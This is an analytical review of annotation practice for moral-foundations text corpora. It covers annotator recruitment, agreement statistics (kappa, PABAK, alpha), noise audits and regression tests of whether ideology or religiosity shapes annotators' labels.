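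In the MFRC training, Trager and colleagues encouraged annotators to avoid stereotypes that might increase agreement but lead them to "ignore their own beliefs". This is good advice if "beliefs" means beliefs about what a comment expresses. But some annotators could have understood it as permission to apply their own moral beliefs, in which case they would be judging right and wrong instead of labelling what the comment expresses.

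Other teams put more weight on agreement. For the Weibo corpus, Cao and colleagues had three trained undergraduates discuss the posts they disagreed about until they reached a consensus. The two Portuguese annotators of MFTCXplain held one round of discussion after they finished labelling, which cleared up some misunderstandings and raised their agreement. Discussion is a good way to correct mistakes, but a confident annotator can also talk a hesitant one out of a reasonable reading, and the final label looks the same in both cases. Teams could avoid losing such readings by releasing the labels from both before and after the discussion.

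### Students or crowd workers

Hoover and colleagues believe that labelling moral concerns takes considerable expertise and training. The makers of the news corpus treated moral judgment as fast and intuitive, and wanted spontaneous responses from many people. They recruited 854 annotators online. According to Nguyen and colleagues, who later reused the data, 557 remained after the exclusion of those who had spent less than 45 minutes on the task and one who had spent too long.

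This removed 35% of the people but only 12% of the highlighted passages. Many of those excluded had probably done little of the work, since they had highlighted about 30 passages each, compared with about 115 for those who remained. Selecting people by time is crude, because it excludes fast readers and keeps anyone who leaves the page open. But unlike selection by agreement, it doesn't penalise a careful annotator for seeing something that others miss.

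*Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* also used crowd labelling. Its 300 participants, recruited through the survey site Prolific, each labelled 40 utterances by children or by adults speaking to children. The table compares the datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Texts | Annotators per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC | 13 students (23 in the released data) | 35,108 tweets | 3 to 8 |
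| MFRC | 5 students | 16,123 comments | 3 to 5 |
| MFTCXplain | 5 students | 3,000 tweets | 1, or 2 for Portuguese |
| Weibo corpus | 3 students | 25,671 posts | 3 |
| News corpus | 557 crowd workers | 992 articles | At least 2 |
| Child language | 300 crowd workers | 1,371 utterances | About 9 on average |

When a student labels thousands of posts, researchers can estimate quite precisely how readily that student sees purity in a post. But they can't generalise from a handful of students to liberals or conservatives. Having each student label another 10,000 posts would not help, because the number of people would stay the same.

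In a crowd, by contrast, each person may label too few texts for researchers to describe them individually. If purity appeared in 2% of texts, as it does in the MFRC, a person who labelled 40 of them would see it less than once on average. With several hundred people, researchers could still compare groups if they recruited enough conservatives and religious people and gave everyone some of the same texts. Crowd members may also know the categories less well than a student with two months of training, so some of their disagreement about authority or purity could be confusion about the definitions.

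Trained students are a reasonable choice for producing labels that follow the theory closely. A large, politically mixed crowd is better for finding out whether ideology affects those labels. Giving the crowd a short training session and then testing them on the definitions might combine some advantages of both, as long as the test does not reward people for agreeing about difficult cases.

### What to record about annotators

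To study how annotators' outlooks affect their labels, researchers need to know each person's ideology, religiosity and moral profile, along with basic facts such as age, education, income and first language. They also need a way to match this information to each person's labels.

The MFTC, MFRC and MFTCXplain teams all collected data on their annotators' ideology and moral profiles. The MFTC team (Hoover and colleagues) also lists education, test scores and a measure of analytic thinking, but nothing about religion. The other two teams asked about religious affiliation. None of the three lists a measure of religiosity, the trait most closely linked to purity. Affiliation doesn't show how religious someone is, since a student who answers "Catholic" may go to Mass every day or may not have been since childhood.

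MFTCXplain gives the most detailed information about its annotators. They reported their political position and completed a scale of social and economic conservatism, which can separate a religious traditionalist from someone who mainly wants lower taxes. They also answered questionnaires on personality, attitudes to inequality and the strictness of social norms. They did all this before labelling, which is the better order. The MFTC annotators filled in the MFQ after spending months learning the theory behind it, which may have influenced their answers.

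Such detailed information creates a privacy problem, especially in a small team. The MFRC records include gender, sexual orientation, age, household income, first language, political ideology and religious affiliation. Two or three of these facts could be enough for a classmate to recognise one of five students at the same university. Trager and colleagues therefore provide the information only on request. The problem is harder still for MFTCXplain, which had only one Persian annotator, so any details published about Persian annotators describe a single person.

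Teams could publish broader categories, such as left or right of centre, or ask researchers to sign an agreement before receiving the full records. However, broad categories do little to protect the only conservative in a group. Annotators are easier to protect in a group of several hundred, where many people share any given combination of traits. Small teams therefore have the most sensitive information, and researchers can also learn the least from them about political groups.

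Ren and colleagues knew that the MFTC team had collected questionnaires from its annotators, but report that these were "not available to us". They trained a model to learn each annotator's tendencies and found clear differences, even among four annotators who had labelled similar tweets. Two of the four were reluctant to mark care or fairness. The other two favoured the harm label over care, but one often marked fairness as a virtue and the other seldom did. Without the questionnaires, Ren and colleagues could not check whether any of these habits were related to the annotators' politics or moral profiles. The averages that Hoover and colleagues published would not have helped, because nobody can match them to individual annotators.

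Access to the questionnaires would make such a check possible, but it would still depend on only two right-leaning students. If both marked authority unusually often, the reason might be their politics or just how those two people read tweets.

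## Measuring how far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree about which moral concerns a post expresses, and in the Twitter corpus they agree less about authority and purity than about care and fairness. Differences in what liberal and conservative annotators notice would produce roughly this pattern, but rare labels or ambiguous posts could also produce it. The size of the gap also depends on which statistic researchers use. Purity is among the labels with the least agreement under one statistic but has the most agreement under another common one.

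### Kappa, PABAK and alpha

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 tweets and decide whether each one expresses purity.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 10 | 20 |
| First annotator: no | 20 | 950 |

The two annotators gave the same answer for 960 of the 1,000 tweets, so their raw agreement is .96. Chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement, because each annotator said yes to only 3% of the tweets. If each had chosen that 3% at random, they would both say yes .03 × .03 of the time and both say no .97 × .97 of the time, for a total agreement of .942.

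Kappa measures how far annotators get beyond that chance level. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) = (.960 − .942) / (1 − .942) ≈ .31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Hoover and colleagues used Fleiss's version, which works for more than two annotators and bases *E*, the agreement expected by chance, on how often the whole group used the label.

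PABAK stands for prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. For a yes-or-no label it sets *E* at .5, as if chance meant tossing a coin, however rare the label is and however differently the annotators use it:

PABAK = 2*A* − 1 = .92

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *D*ₒ is the proportion of pairs of labels on the same text that differ, and *D*ₑ is the proportion that would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the texts:

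α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ = 1 − .0400 / .0582 ≈ .31

Alpha is almost the same as kappa here, but it also works when each annotator has labelled only some of the texts. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) gives this as the reason for using it.

### What each number hides

Raw agreement and PABAK mostly reflect the 950 tweets that neither person marked. If an annotator who never marks purity replaced the second one, raw agreement would rise to .97 and PABAK to .94, while kappa would fall to 0. PABAK can therefore be high for a rare label even when one annotator never applies that label.

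*Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (Weber, Mangus and colleagues, 2018) lists the agreement reported by earlier studies. In one of these, two students labelled children's television programmes. Their alphas were 1.00 for fairness and loyalty but 0 for authority and purity, because at least one student had marked those two foundations absent every time.

Kappa has a different weakness, as it tends to be lower for rare labels even when annotators recognise them as well as common ones. Imagine annotators who each catch 80% of the posts that express a foundation and wrongly mark 5% of the rest. If 20% of posts express the foundation, their kappa is .56. If only 2% do, it is .18. Kappa may be lower for purity than for care partly because purity is rarer.

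Alpha shares this weakness, and it can also be too high when researchers combine topics. Suppose each annotator marks a random fifth of the tweets on one topic and none on another topic of the same size. Their agreement within the first topic is no better than chance, but alpha for the two topics together is about .11, only because the annotators could tell the two topics apart.

All three statistics also average over annotators. Ren points out in *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts* that annotators' reliability and bias vary by person and by topic. A plain count is a helpful addition to the statistics. In the worked example, both annotators saw purity in 10 of the 50 tweets where at least one did.

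### Agreement on Twitter

The table gives Fleiss's kappa for each label and topic in the MFTC. The last two columns are simple averages over the seven topics.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Black Lives Matter | Baltimore | Election | Hate speech | #MeToo | Sandy | Mean kappa | Mean PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .25 | .42 | .33 | .32 | .10 | .28 | .44 | .31 | .80 |
| Harm | .20 | .39 | .18 | .30 | .37 | .35 | .46 | .32 | .70 |
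| Fairness | .31 | .53 | .17 | .44 | .03 | .33 | .33 | .31 | .81 |
| Cheating | .25 | .49 | .27 | .41 | .16 | .36 | .42 | .34 | .74 |
| Loyalty | .23 | .64 | .32 | .22 | .11 | .33 | .20 | .29 | .80 |
| Betrayal | .06 | .36 | .24 | .17 | .13 | .18 | .18 | .19 | .82 |
| Authority | .31 | .54 | −.01 | .18 | −.10 | .19 | .29 | .20 | .77 |
| Subversion | .19 | .53 | .05 | .23 | .08 | .17 | .24 | .21 | .77 |
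| Purity | .20 | .28 | .23 | .19 | .10 | .28 | .16 | .21 | .90 |
| Degradation | .19 | .27 | .11 | .22 | .07 | .28 | .19 | .19 | .83 |
| Nonmoral | .02 | .32 | .57 | .29 | .21 | .36 | .33 | .30 | .41 |

Annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was lower for the binding foundations than for care and fairness, except for loyalty, which scored close to those two. Measured by PABAK, agreement was highest for purity and lowest for harm, excluding the nonmoral label. Hoover and colleagues concluded from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high". That is true of the labels as a whole, most of which are shared decisions to leave a label off, but it doesn't reliably indicate whether a second person would confirm a purity label.

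Hoover and colleagues' table also has a column headed "All", but every figure in it is identical to the figure for Hurricane Sandy, so the column can't be a summary of the whole corpus.

A label's kappa and PABAK together also show roughly how often annotators used it. PABAK gives the observed agreement, and combining this with kappa gives the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the label's frequency. For loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, the estimate is 10% of judgments, which matches the 10% of tweets given that label by majority vote.

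For Hurricane Sandy, the calculation supports the earlier suspicion that some label counts are in the wrong rows. It implies that annotators marked harm in about 20% of their judgments and betrayal in 6%, but the counts put harm at 4% of tweets and betrayal at 21%. Three people labelled every Sandy tweet, so a majority for betrayal on 21% of tweets would require betrayal marks in at least 14% of judgments. The counts for harm and betrayal are probably swapped. The degradation count is doubtful too, since annotators seem to have marked degradation in under 4% of judgments, too few for the 14% of tweets that Hoover and colleagues report.

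Kappa for authority is negative in the hate speech tweets. Annotators marked authority in about 11% of their judgments, but only 29 of the 4,961 tweets received the label by majority vote. Random marking at that rate would have produced about 170. Most likely one annotator used the label far more often than the others, and the majority vote removed nearly all of that person's authority labels.

Ren and colleagues calculated alpha for the whole corpus, treating the virtue and vice of each foundation separately. They found low to moderate agreement throughout, with noticeably lower agreement for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness. Loyalty does worse in their analysis than in the table above, perhaps because the table's average weights every topic equally and includes the unusually high figure for Black Lives Matter.

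### Agreement on Reddit and in the news

Comparing the MFRC's majority-vote counts with Nguyen and colleagues' counts, which include every comment that at least one annotator marked, gives a rough estimate of agreement. If every comment had exactly three annotators, the minimum that Trager and colleagues used, kappa would be between .1 and .4 for purity and between .2 and .7 for care, depending on how many majorities were unanimous. Agreement is therefore probably lower for purity than for care on Reddit as well, but the ranges overlap.

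Weber and colleagues compared how far students with different amounts of training agreed when labelling political news articles from the *New York Times*, Reuters, CBS News and the *Washington Post*. Nineteen students studied the theory in year-long honours seminars, with about two and a half hours of training and practice a week. More than 220 others had only an hour of online training. Agreement was generally rather low, and the highly trained students did not agree substantially more than the rest.

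Weber and colleagues list earlier studies, most of which reported agreement above .70. They suspect that researchers sometimes reached such figures in ways that reduced validity. Hoover and colleagues had the same worry about training annotators until they agree.

### Why annotators agree less about the binding foundations

Low agreement between annotators has at least five possible explanations: the labels are rare, the posts are short and ambiguous, the categories are vague, the annotators are careless, or the annotators have different moral outlooks. More than one could be true.

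Rarity probably explains part of the gap, since the three foundations with the lowest alphas are also the three rarest. In the MFTC, annotators marked purity in 9% of their judgments and loyalty and authority in about 14% each, compared with 19% for fairness and 20% for care. But rarity can't explain all of it. Subversion has a kappa of only .17 in the #MeToo tweets, where about 18% of tweets have that label, while authority has a kappa of .54 in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where it appears in just 5%.

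The Black Lives Matter tweets suggest that how clearly a tweet expresses authority matters more. Hoover and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words from a moral dictionary, and its F1 for authority was .73 on Black Lives Matter, .16 on the Baltimore protests and .00 on hate speech. The seven topics rank in nearly the same order by annotators' agreement about authority as by the classifier's F1. Mostly liberal students therefore seem able to recognise authority consistently when people express it in obvious words. This evidence is partly circular, because the classifier had to predict the annotators' majority votes, and inconsistent labels are harder to predict. The students may also have known the language of Black Lives Matter better than that of other topics.

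The categories are vague in places. Hoover and colleagues' guide gives the example of someone praying for another person's well-being, which could be purity, care or both. It allows both labels but asks annotators to be somewhat conservative, and two careful people could apply that advice differently. But if annotators had mainly confused one foundation with another, they should have agreed much better about whether a tweet was moral at all. The average kappa for the nonmoral label is only .30, about the same as for care, and for the All Lives Matter tweets it is .02, barely better than chance.

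Carelessness seems the weakest of the five as a general explanation. Weber and colleagues' honours students had good reason to take care because they were preparing to present their work at a conference, yet they did little better than students who labelled articles for course credit. Careless mistakes should also be hard to predict, but much of the disagreement is predictable. Ren and colleagues predicted individual labels better once their model had learned each annotator's habits, and the improvement was larger for the binding foundations.

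Disagreement can also be predicted from the text alone. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models on arguments that four people had labelled for values such as achievement and personal security. Their best model had an average F1 of .80 at predicting whether the four would disagree, compared with .51 for random guessing. The labels did not cover moral foundations, and some of the predictable disagreement may be mistakes caused by difficult texts. Still, the result would be hard to explain if the annotators had chosen labels at random.

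The remaining possible source of disagreement is a difference in outlook. Annotators clearly have different labelling habits, as the hate speech tweets suggest, but someone who often marks authority may just have a low threshold for the label. Outlook probably matters more when annotators judge whether something is acceptable than when they interpret a text. In *That is Unacceptable*, a study of "cancelling" people online, annotators reached an alpha of .501 on stance but only .222 on acceptability.

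Experiments designed to separate the explanations would give better evidence. Each test below changes one thing and could use the same pool of annotators.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare labels | Choose posts so that every foundation is equally common | The gap between foundations shrinks |
| Ambiguous posts | Show the same posts with the conversation around them | Agreement rises, especially on binding foundations |
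| Vague categories | Combine loyalty, authority and purity into one label | Annotators agree much better about the combined label |
| Carelessness | Ask people to label the same posts again weeks later | They often contradict their own earlier labels |
| Different outlooks | Give the same posts to many people of known ideology and religiosity | Their labels are stable, and people with similar outlooks give similar labels |

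The repeat test is the most useful one to add to an ordinary labelling project, because it takes little extra work and shows how much of the disagreement between annotators could reflect their outlook. If annotators contradict themselves about purity almost as often as they contradict one another, ideology can explain little of their disagreement.

### Noise audits

Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, treated disagreement between annotators as noise and tested two ways of removing it from the MFTC, the MFRC and the news corpus.

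One method removes whole texts whose labels have high entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each label's share of all the labels that annotators gave the text. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same single label and rises as the labels spread out. One tweet about Freddie Gray's injuries and death had two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral, and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is 1.75 (using natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels.

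The other method removes individual judgments. A language model converts each text into a vector, so that similar texts are close together. For a given judgment, *a* is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label. The silhouette coefficient is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). It is low when a text is more like texts with a different label. The text can stay in the dataset if other annotators gave it a more typical label.

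Mokhberian and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict each text's most common label. Removing low-silhouette judgments improved its F1 and accuracy on all three corpora. Removing high-entropy texts helped on the MFTC and slightly on the MFRC, but not on the news corpus. Each news annotator had looked for one assigned foundation, so many passages had a single label and an entropy of zero, even if that label was wrong. Removing the same amount of data at random did not help on any corpus.

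These gains are less impressive than they look, because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered each corpus before dividing it into training and test data, which removed difficult cases from the test too. A classifier can score higher on an easier test without learning anything more. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule this out, because random removal leaves the test about as hard as before. A fairer experiment would filter only the training data and test every classifier on the same unfiltered texts.

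Entropy is also a poor measure of disagreement when a text can have several labels. If four annotators all mark a tweet as both harm and cheating, they agree perfectly, but the tweet's entropy is .69. The method therefore tends to remove tweets that express several concerns. Mokhberian and colleagues say that the Freddie Gray tweet does contain several moral dimensions, so discarding it as noise is hard to justify.

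The silhouette method is more likely to delete a minority reading. Suppose one devout annotator marks "They serve shots where my grandmother's coffin stood" as purity and two others mark it nonmoral. The sentence has little in common with posts about sacred or disgusting things, so the purity judgment would probably get a low score. The audit would delete it and keep the other two, although the devout annotator may have understood the writer best.

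Mokhberian and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest removing data separately within each demographic group, or giving priority to keeping minorities' judgments. Either would require information about annotators that Ren and colleagues could not obtain for the MFTC. Homayounirad and colleagues propose using predicted disagreement to collect more labels for the texts that people are likely to read differently, which avoids the problem.

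## Testing whether ideology or religiosity explains disagreement

Annotators sometimes label the same post differently, whether or not they share the same politics. To show that ideology matters, researchers have to separate its effect from the effects of each person's labelling habits and the content of the posts. Few have tried this with moral foundation labels. Researchers who study offensive speech know much more about their annotators, but their results seem to conflict. Some find that conservatives and liberals rate the same comments differently, while others find that hardly any general annotator trait matters once the analysis accounts for individual habits.

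### A regression for one label

A sound test takes one label at a time and predicts whether a particular annotator will give it to a particular text:

logit P(*y*ᵢⱼ = 1) = *α* + *βI*ⱼ + *γC*ᵢ + *δI*ⱼ*C*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ

The table explains the terms, using purity as the label and a mention of religion as the content.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y*ᵢⱼ | 1 if annotator *j* marked text *i* as purity, 0 if not |
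| logit P | The logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)) |
| *α* | The starting level for a moderate annotator and a text that doesn't mention religion |
| *I*ⱼ | The annotator's ideology, from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative) |
| *β* | The effect of one step to the right on texts that don't mention religion |
| *C*ᵢ | 1 if the text mentions religion, 0 if not |
| *γ* | The effect of a mention of religion on a moderate annotator |
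| *δ* | The interaction: how much the effect of ideology changes when the text mentions religion |
| *u*ⱼ | The annotator's random intercept: how readily this person marks purity, beyond what ideology predicts |
| *v*ᵢ | The text's random intercept: how strongly this text attracts the label from everyone, beyond what its content predicts |

The random intercepts come from normal distributions centred on zero, and the regression estimates how widely each one spreads.

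The interaction matters because ideology may affect only some texts. Suppose *β* is 0, *δ* is 0.3, and a moderate annotator has a 10% chance of marking purity in a typical post about religion. The chance is about 17% for an annotator two steps to the right and about 6% for one two steps to the left. These two annotators are equally likely to mark purity in any other post. If only one post in fifty mentions religion, their overall rates of marking purity will be almost the same, and a regression without the interaction will probably miss the difference.

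The regression should include separate terms for religiosity and ideology. Religious Americans tend to be more conservative, so leaving religiosity out would make part of its effect look like an effect of ideology. Their effects can be separated only if the group includes some religious liberals and secular conservatives, but the correlation between the traits is manageable. If they correlate at .5, the standard errors are about 15% larger than if they were unrelated. At .7 they are 40% larger, which a researcher can offset by recruiting about twice as many people.

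### Why each annotator needs an intercept

Without *u*ⱼ, the regression treats 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested how much this matters in POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens's original analysis had an intercept for each text but not for each annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa repeated it with and without annotator intercepts, and the table shows some of their results. Each difference compares a group with a reference group.

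| Group | Difference, text intercepts only | Standard error | Difference, both intercepts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | .18 | .04 | .19 | .16 |
| Hispanic annotators | −.41 | .08 | −.40 | .28 |
| Aged 30–34 | −.28 | .04 | −.28 | .15 |
| Aged 60–64 | .20 | .05 | .19 | .18 |

The differences between groups hardly changed, but the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, and no annotator trait's effect was still statistically significant. The groups in this sample did give different ratings, but with 262 people, differences of this size could easily have come from which individuals happened to sign up.

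The increase also gives a rough idea of how much annotators' habits matter. If each person gives *m* ratings, and a share *ρ* of the variation left over after allowing for the texts comes from stable differences between people, leaving out the annotator intercepts makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

POPQUORN's annotators gave about 50 ratings each, so a factor of 3.6 implies that *ρ* is about a quarter. The average annotator in the Twitter corpus (MFTC) labelled about 5,600 tweets. Even if *ρ* were only .05 there, standard errors calculated without annotator intercepts would be about 17 times too small, and almost any annotator trait would look significant.

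Some people react more strongly than others to a mention of religion, for reasons unrelated to politics. Strictly, the regression should therefore also include a random slope, which lets the effect of *C*ᵢ vary from person to person. Without one, the estimate of the interaction, *δ*, will look more certain than it is.

### Why thirteen annotators are not enough

Of the 13 students known to have labelled the MFTC, two were right of centre. Suppose that each had labelled an unlimited number of tweets, so that researchers knew exactly how readily each one marked authority. The standard error of the difference between the two right-leaning students and the other eleven would still be

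*σ* √(1/2 + 1/11) ≈ 0.77*σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual habits among people with the same politics. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference would have to be about 1.7*σ*. If the true difference were that large, a randomly chosen conservative would mark authority more readily than a randomly chosen liberal almost nine times out of ten.

The true effect is probably much smaller. If it were half a standard deviation, a study of these 13 students would have about a 9% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 63 liberals and 63 conservatives.

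Using the full scale from very liberal to conservative, instead of two groups, barely helps, because the estimated habits of a liberal and a conservative would still have to differ by about 1.7*σ*. The estimate would also depend heavily on the only student who chose "conservative", who would supply about 40% of the information about the slope.

Thirteen people form 78 possible pairs, so if ideology had no effect, the two right-leaning students would have a 1 in 78 chance of being the two who marked authority most often. Such a result would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the MFTC has ten moral labels and the pair could have marked any of them most or least often. If the labels were independent, the chance of the pair coming at the top or bottom for at least one label would be about 23%.

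### Direct tests on foundation labels

Almost no published research tests whether annotators' ideology affects their moral foundation labels. Hoover and colleagues thought it likely that annotators' politics would substantially influence how they labelled moral values in political tweets, though not how they labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They collected the MFTC questionnaires partly so that others could study this, but had not yet made full use of them themselves. Trager and colleagues likewise left the effect of annotators' traits in MFTCXplain to future research. Ren and colleagues, who could not get the MFTC questionnaires, suggested comparing annotators' ideology with the annotator types their model had identified.

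Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) report the clearest direct test, using their news corpus, in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*. They recruited online annotators to match the US population in gender and political affiliation. The sample still leaned slightly left, so they ran a sensitivity analysis, which found no significant differences in the annotations. This is encouraging because the sample was much larger and more politically mixed than any of the student teams.

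This result is weaker evidence about the Twitter and Reddit labels, because each annotator in the study was looking for one assigned foundation. A liberal who wouldn't think of purity unprompted may find it easily when asked to highlight it. If ideology mainly affects what people notice, assigning a foundation would remove much of its effect. A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero, and how informative it is depends on how small a difference the analysis could have detected.

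Hopp and colleagues list political orientation among the traits that earlier work found to predict how well annotators agree about moral content. This doesn't show that liberals and conservatives favour different labels, because one group might just be less consistent. Hopp and colleagues' dictionary also finds more loyalty and authority language in Breitbart and more care and fairness language in the *Huffington Post*, which they argue shows that it has no political bias. But a dictionary made entirely by liberals could easily produce the same pattern, provided that liberals can recognise an appeal to loyalty.

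Their project also produced what may be the best existing material for a stronger test. Each annotator labelled 15 randomly chosen articles and five that everyone labelled. Hopp and colleagues left the five shared articles out of the dictionary and kept them for separate analyses. If the 557 people who finished the task were spread evenly over the five foundations, about 110 looked for each foundation in each shared article. That is enough to compare liberals with conservatives on identical texts, but five articles are too few to show which kinds of content divide them.

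*Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer dataset in which all annotators also labelled the same texts. Its 24 annotators each labelled 2,000 Reddit posts and answered a range of psychological questionnaires. The main aim was to predict individual annotators' labels at lower cost. Kappa for whether a post was moral at all was only .26. A shortage of moral labels can't explain the low kappa, because the average annotator marked 64% of the posts as moral. Two randomly chosen annotators would have given the same answer about 66% of the time, compared with 54% by chance.

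In one post, a British expatriate who was moved by a "brilliant unifying speech" wishes the United States well. Golazizian and colleagues print six annotators' answers, and four of the six called the post moral. Perhaps those four saw an appeal to loyalty and the other two saw only good wishes. Every annotator labeled every post, so differences between their labels can't come from having been given different posts. But 24 people are too few to detect a modest effect of ideology. Even with 12 liberals and 12 conservatives, the two groups' averages would need to differ by about 0.85 standard deviations to reach significance.

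### Ratings of offensive speech

Researchers have far more data on how people rate offensive or toxic comments than on how they label moral foundations. Rating such comments is closer to judging right and wrong than to labelling a writer's concern, so ideology is likely to affect these ratings more than it affects foundation labels.

According to Maurer and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated texts in African American English as more toxic. Because these differences run in opposite directions, an average over both kinds of text could show little or no difference between conservatives and liberals. The ratings of African American English may also reflect unfamiliarity with the dialect, which could lead an annotator to mistake a friendly remark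 for an insult.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked at moral profiles instead of ideology. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive" and then completed the MFQ-2. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others relied on their own.

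Davani and colleagues sorted the participants into six clusters with similar moral profiles. For each cluster, they divided the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Only one moral cluster had a ratio significantly above 1 (1.46). Another, made up of people who had endorsed the questionnaire's statements least, had a ratio of .75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Grouping participants by region instead gave ratios from 1.00 to 1.36, and six of the eight were significantly above 1. But agreement was low in every group, with reliability never exceeding .18.

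This seems to suggest that where people live affects their ratings more than their moral profile does. However, the clusters are a crude measure of moral outlook. People in one cluster agreed most with every part of the questionnaire, and those in another agreed least with most parts. The clusters may therefore partly separate people who tend to agree with any statement from more sceptical respondents. A cluster of people who score high on care and low on authority would be more useful for studying ideology than one of people who score high on everything.

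Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people. The standard deviation of the regions' majority ratings was .47 for these comments, .41 for randomly selected ones, and .31 for those that a program trained on the MFTC had identified as expressing moral concerns. Moral language did not, in itself, make people from different regions disagree more. However, the gap between moral and random comments may be partly artificial, because Davani and colleagues drew the "random" ones mainly from comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

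### Reading a comment and judging it

*That is Unacceptable* introduced CADE, a dataset of YouTube comments about six celebrities who had faced public condemnation, including J.K. Rowling, Kanye West and Ellen DeGeneres. The 57 annotators, all recruited in Europe, were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 researchers. They watched a short news video about each controversy and labelled about 35 comments on it. For each comment, they first decided whether the writer was attacking the celebrity, defending them or neutral, and then rated the comment from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

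The annotators agreed much more about the writer's stance (an alpha of .501) than about acceptability (.222). The two questions had different numbers of answers, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much more subjective the acceptability question is. Foundation labels are more like the stance question.

The annotators also completed the older MFQ. An algorithm divided them into two clusters, and the 16 people in the smaller one cared more about loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41. Moral profiles did not correlate significantly with age, gender or whether someone was an activist, researcher or student, although only 2 of the 17 activists were in the smaller cluster. The table gives the clusters' average ratings of how unacceptable the comments were.

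| Comments about | Lower on binding foundations (41 people) | Higher on binding foundations (16 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | −.06 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | −.05 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | −.13 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | .13 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | .22 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | −.12 |
| All six | 2.03 | 2.03 | .00 |

The clusters have the same overall average, but each has a higher average than the other for some celebrities. In the regression above, this would appear as an interaction with no main effect. Women and men did differ overall, averaging 2.07 and 1.96.

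The clusters also read some comments differently. People who scored higher on the binding foundations saw 21% of the comments about Rowling as attacks on her, compared with 13% for the others. So moral outlook might affect how people interpret comments as well as how they judge them.

None of these differences is large, and they are differences between raw averages. Each annotator saw only a tenth of the comments, so the 16 people in the smaller cluster may have seen somewhat harsher or milder ones. One or two unusual people could also shift the average of such a small group. The annotators did not report their ideology or religiosity, either of which could explain a high score on the binding foundations.

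### Results with an intercept for every annotator

Maurer and colleagues analysed POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language, giving each annotator and each text its own intercept. They also included many text features, such as the number of slurs or hedging words, and interactions between these features and the annotators' traits. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

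| Dataset | Annotators | Ideology, religion or moral profile recorded | Annotator traits with a surviving main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | Unclear | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | Ideology and religious affiliation | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Moral profile | Care, in both halves of the sample |
| Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data | 10,958 | Political affiliation and importance of religion | Views about the particular comment, in all three subsets |

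POPQUORN provides little evidence about whether ideology explains disagreement. Maurer and colleagues mention politics when they describe the dataset, but don't list it among the variables they used.

The hate speech data are more informative. No main effect of ideology survived, but two interactions did. One was with age. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The other was with words that express surprise, such as "shockingly" and "disaster". The age result is easier to explain, because older people may have firmer political views or attach different meanings to "liberal" and "conservative". However, nobody predicted either result, and the regression had 677 terms.

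For D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues split the annotators at random into two halves and analysed each separately. Of the traits they tested, which included purity and authority, only an annotator's care score had a main effect in both halves. This makes sense for a task about offensive language, which people often object to because it hurts someone.

Only about half of the surviving effects in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the annotator pool, although the two groups had similar traits and rated the same comments. For instance, Egyptian annotators responded differently to abusive words in one half, but this effect did not survive in the other. A group difference found in one sample of about 2,150 people may therefore not appear in another.

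The lack of main effects does not prove that ideology has no influence. The analysis used a prior that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible when there are hundreds of possible effects. But this prior can also hide a modest effect that a study designed to test only ideology would detect, and Maurer and colleagues call their approach conservative. Some of the interactions that remained, however, may be less certain than they look, because the regressions had no random slopes.

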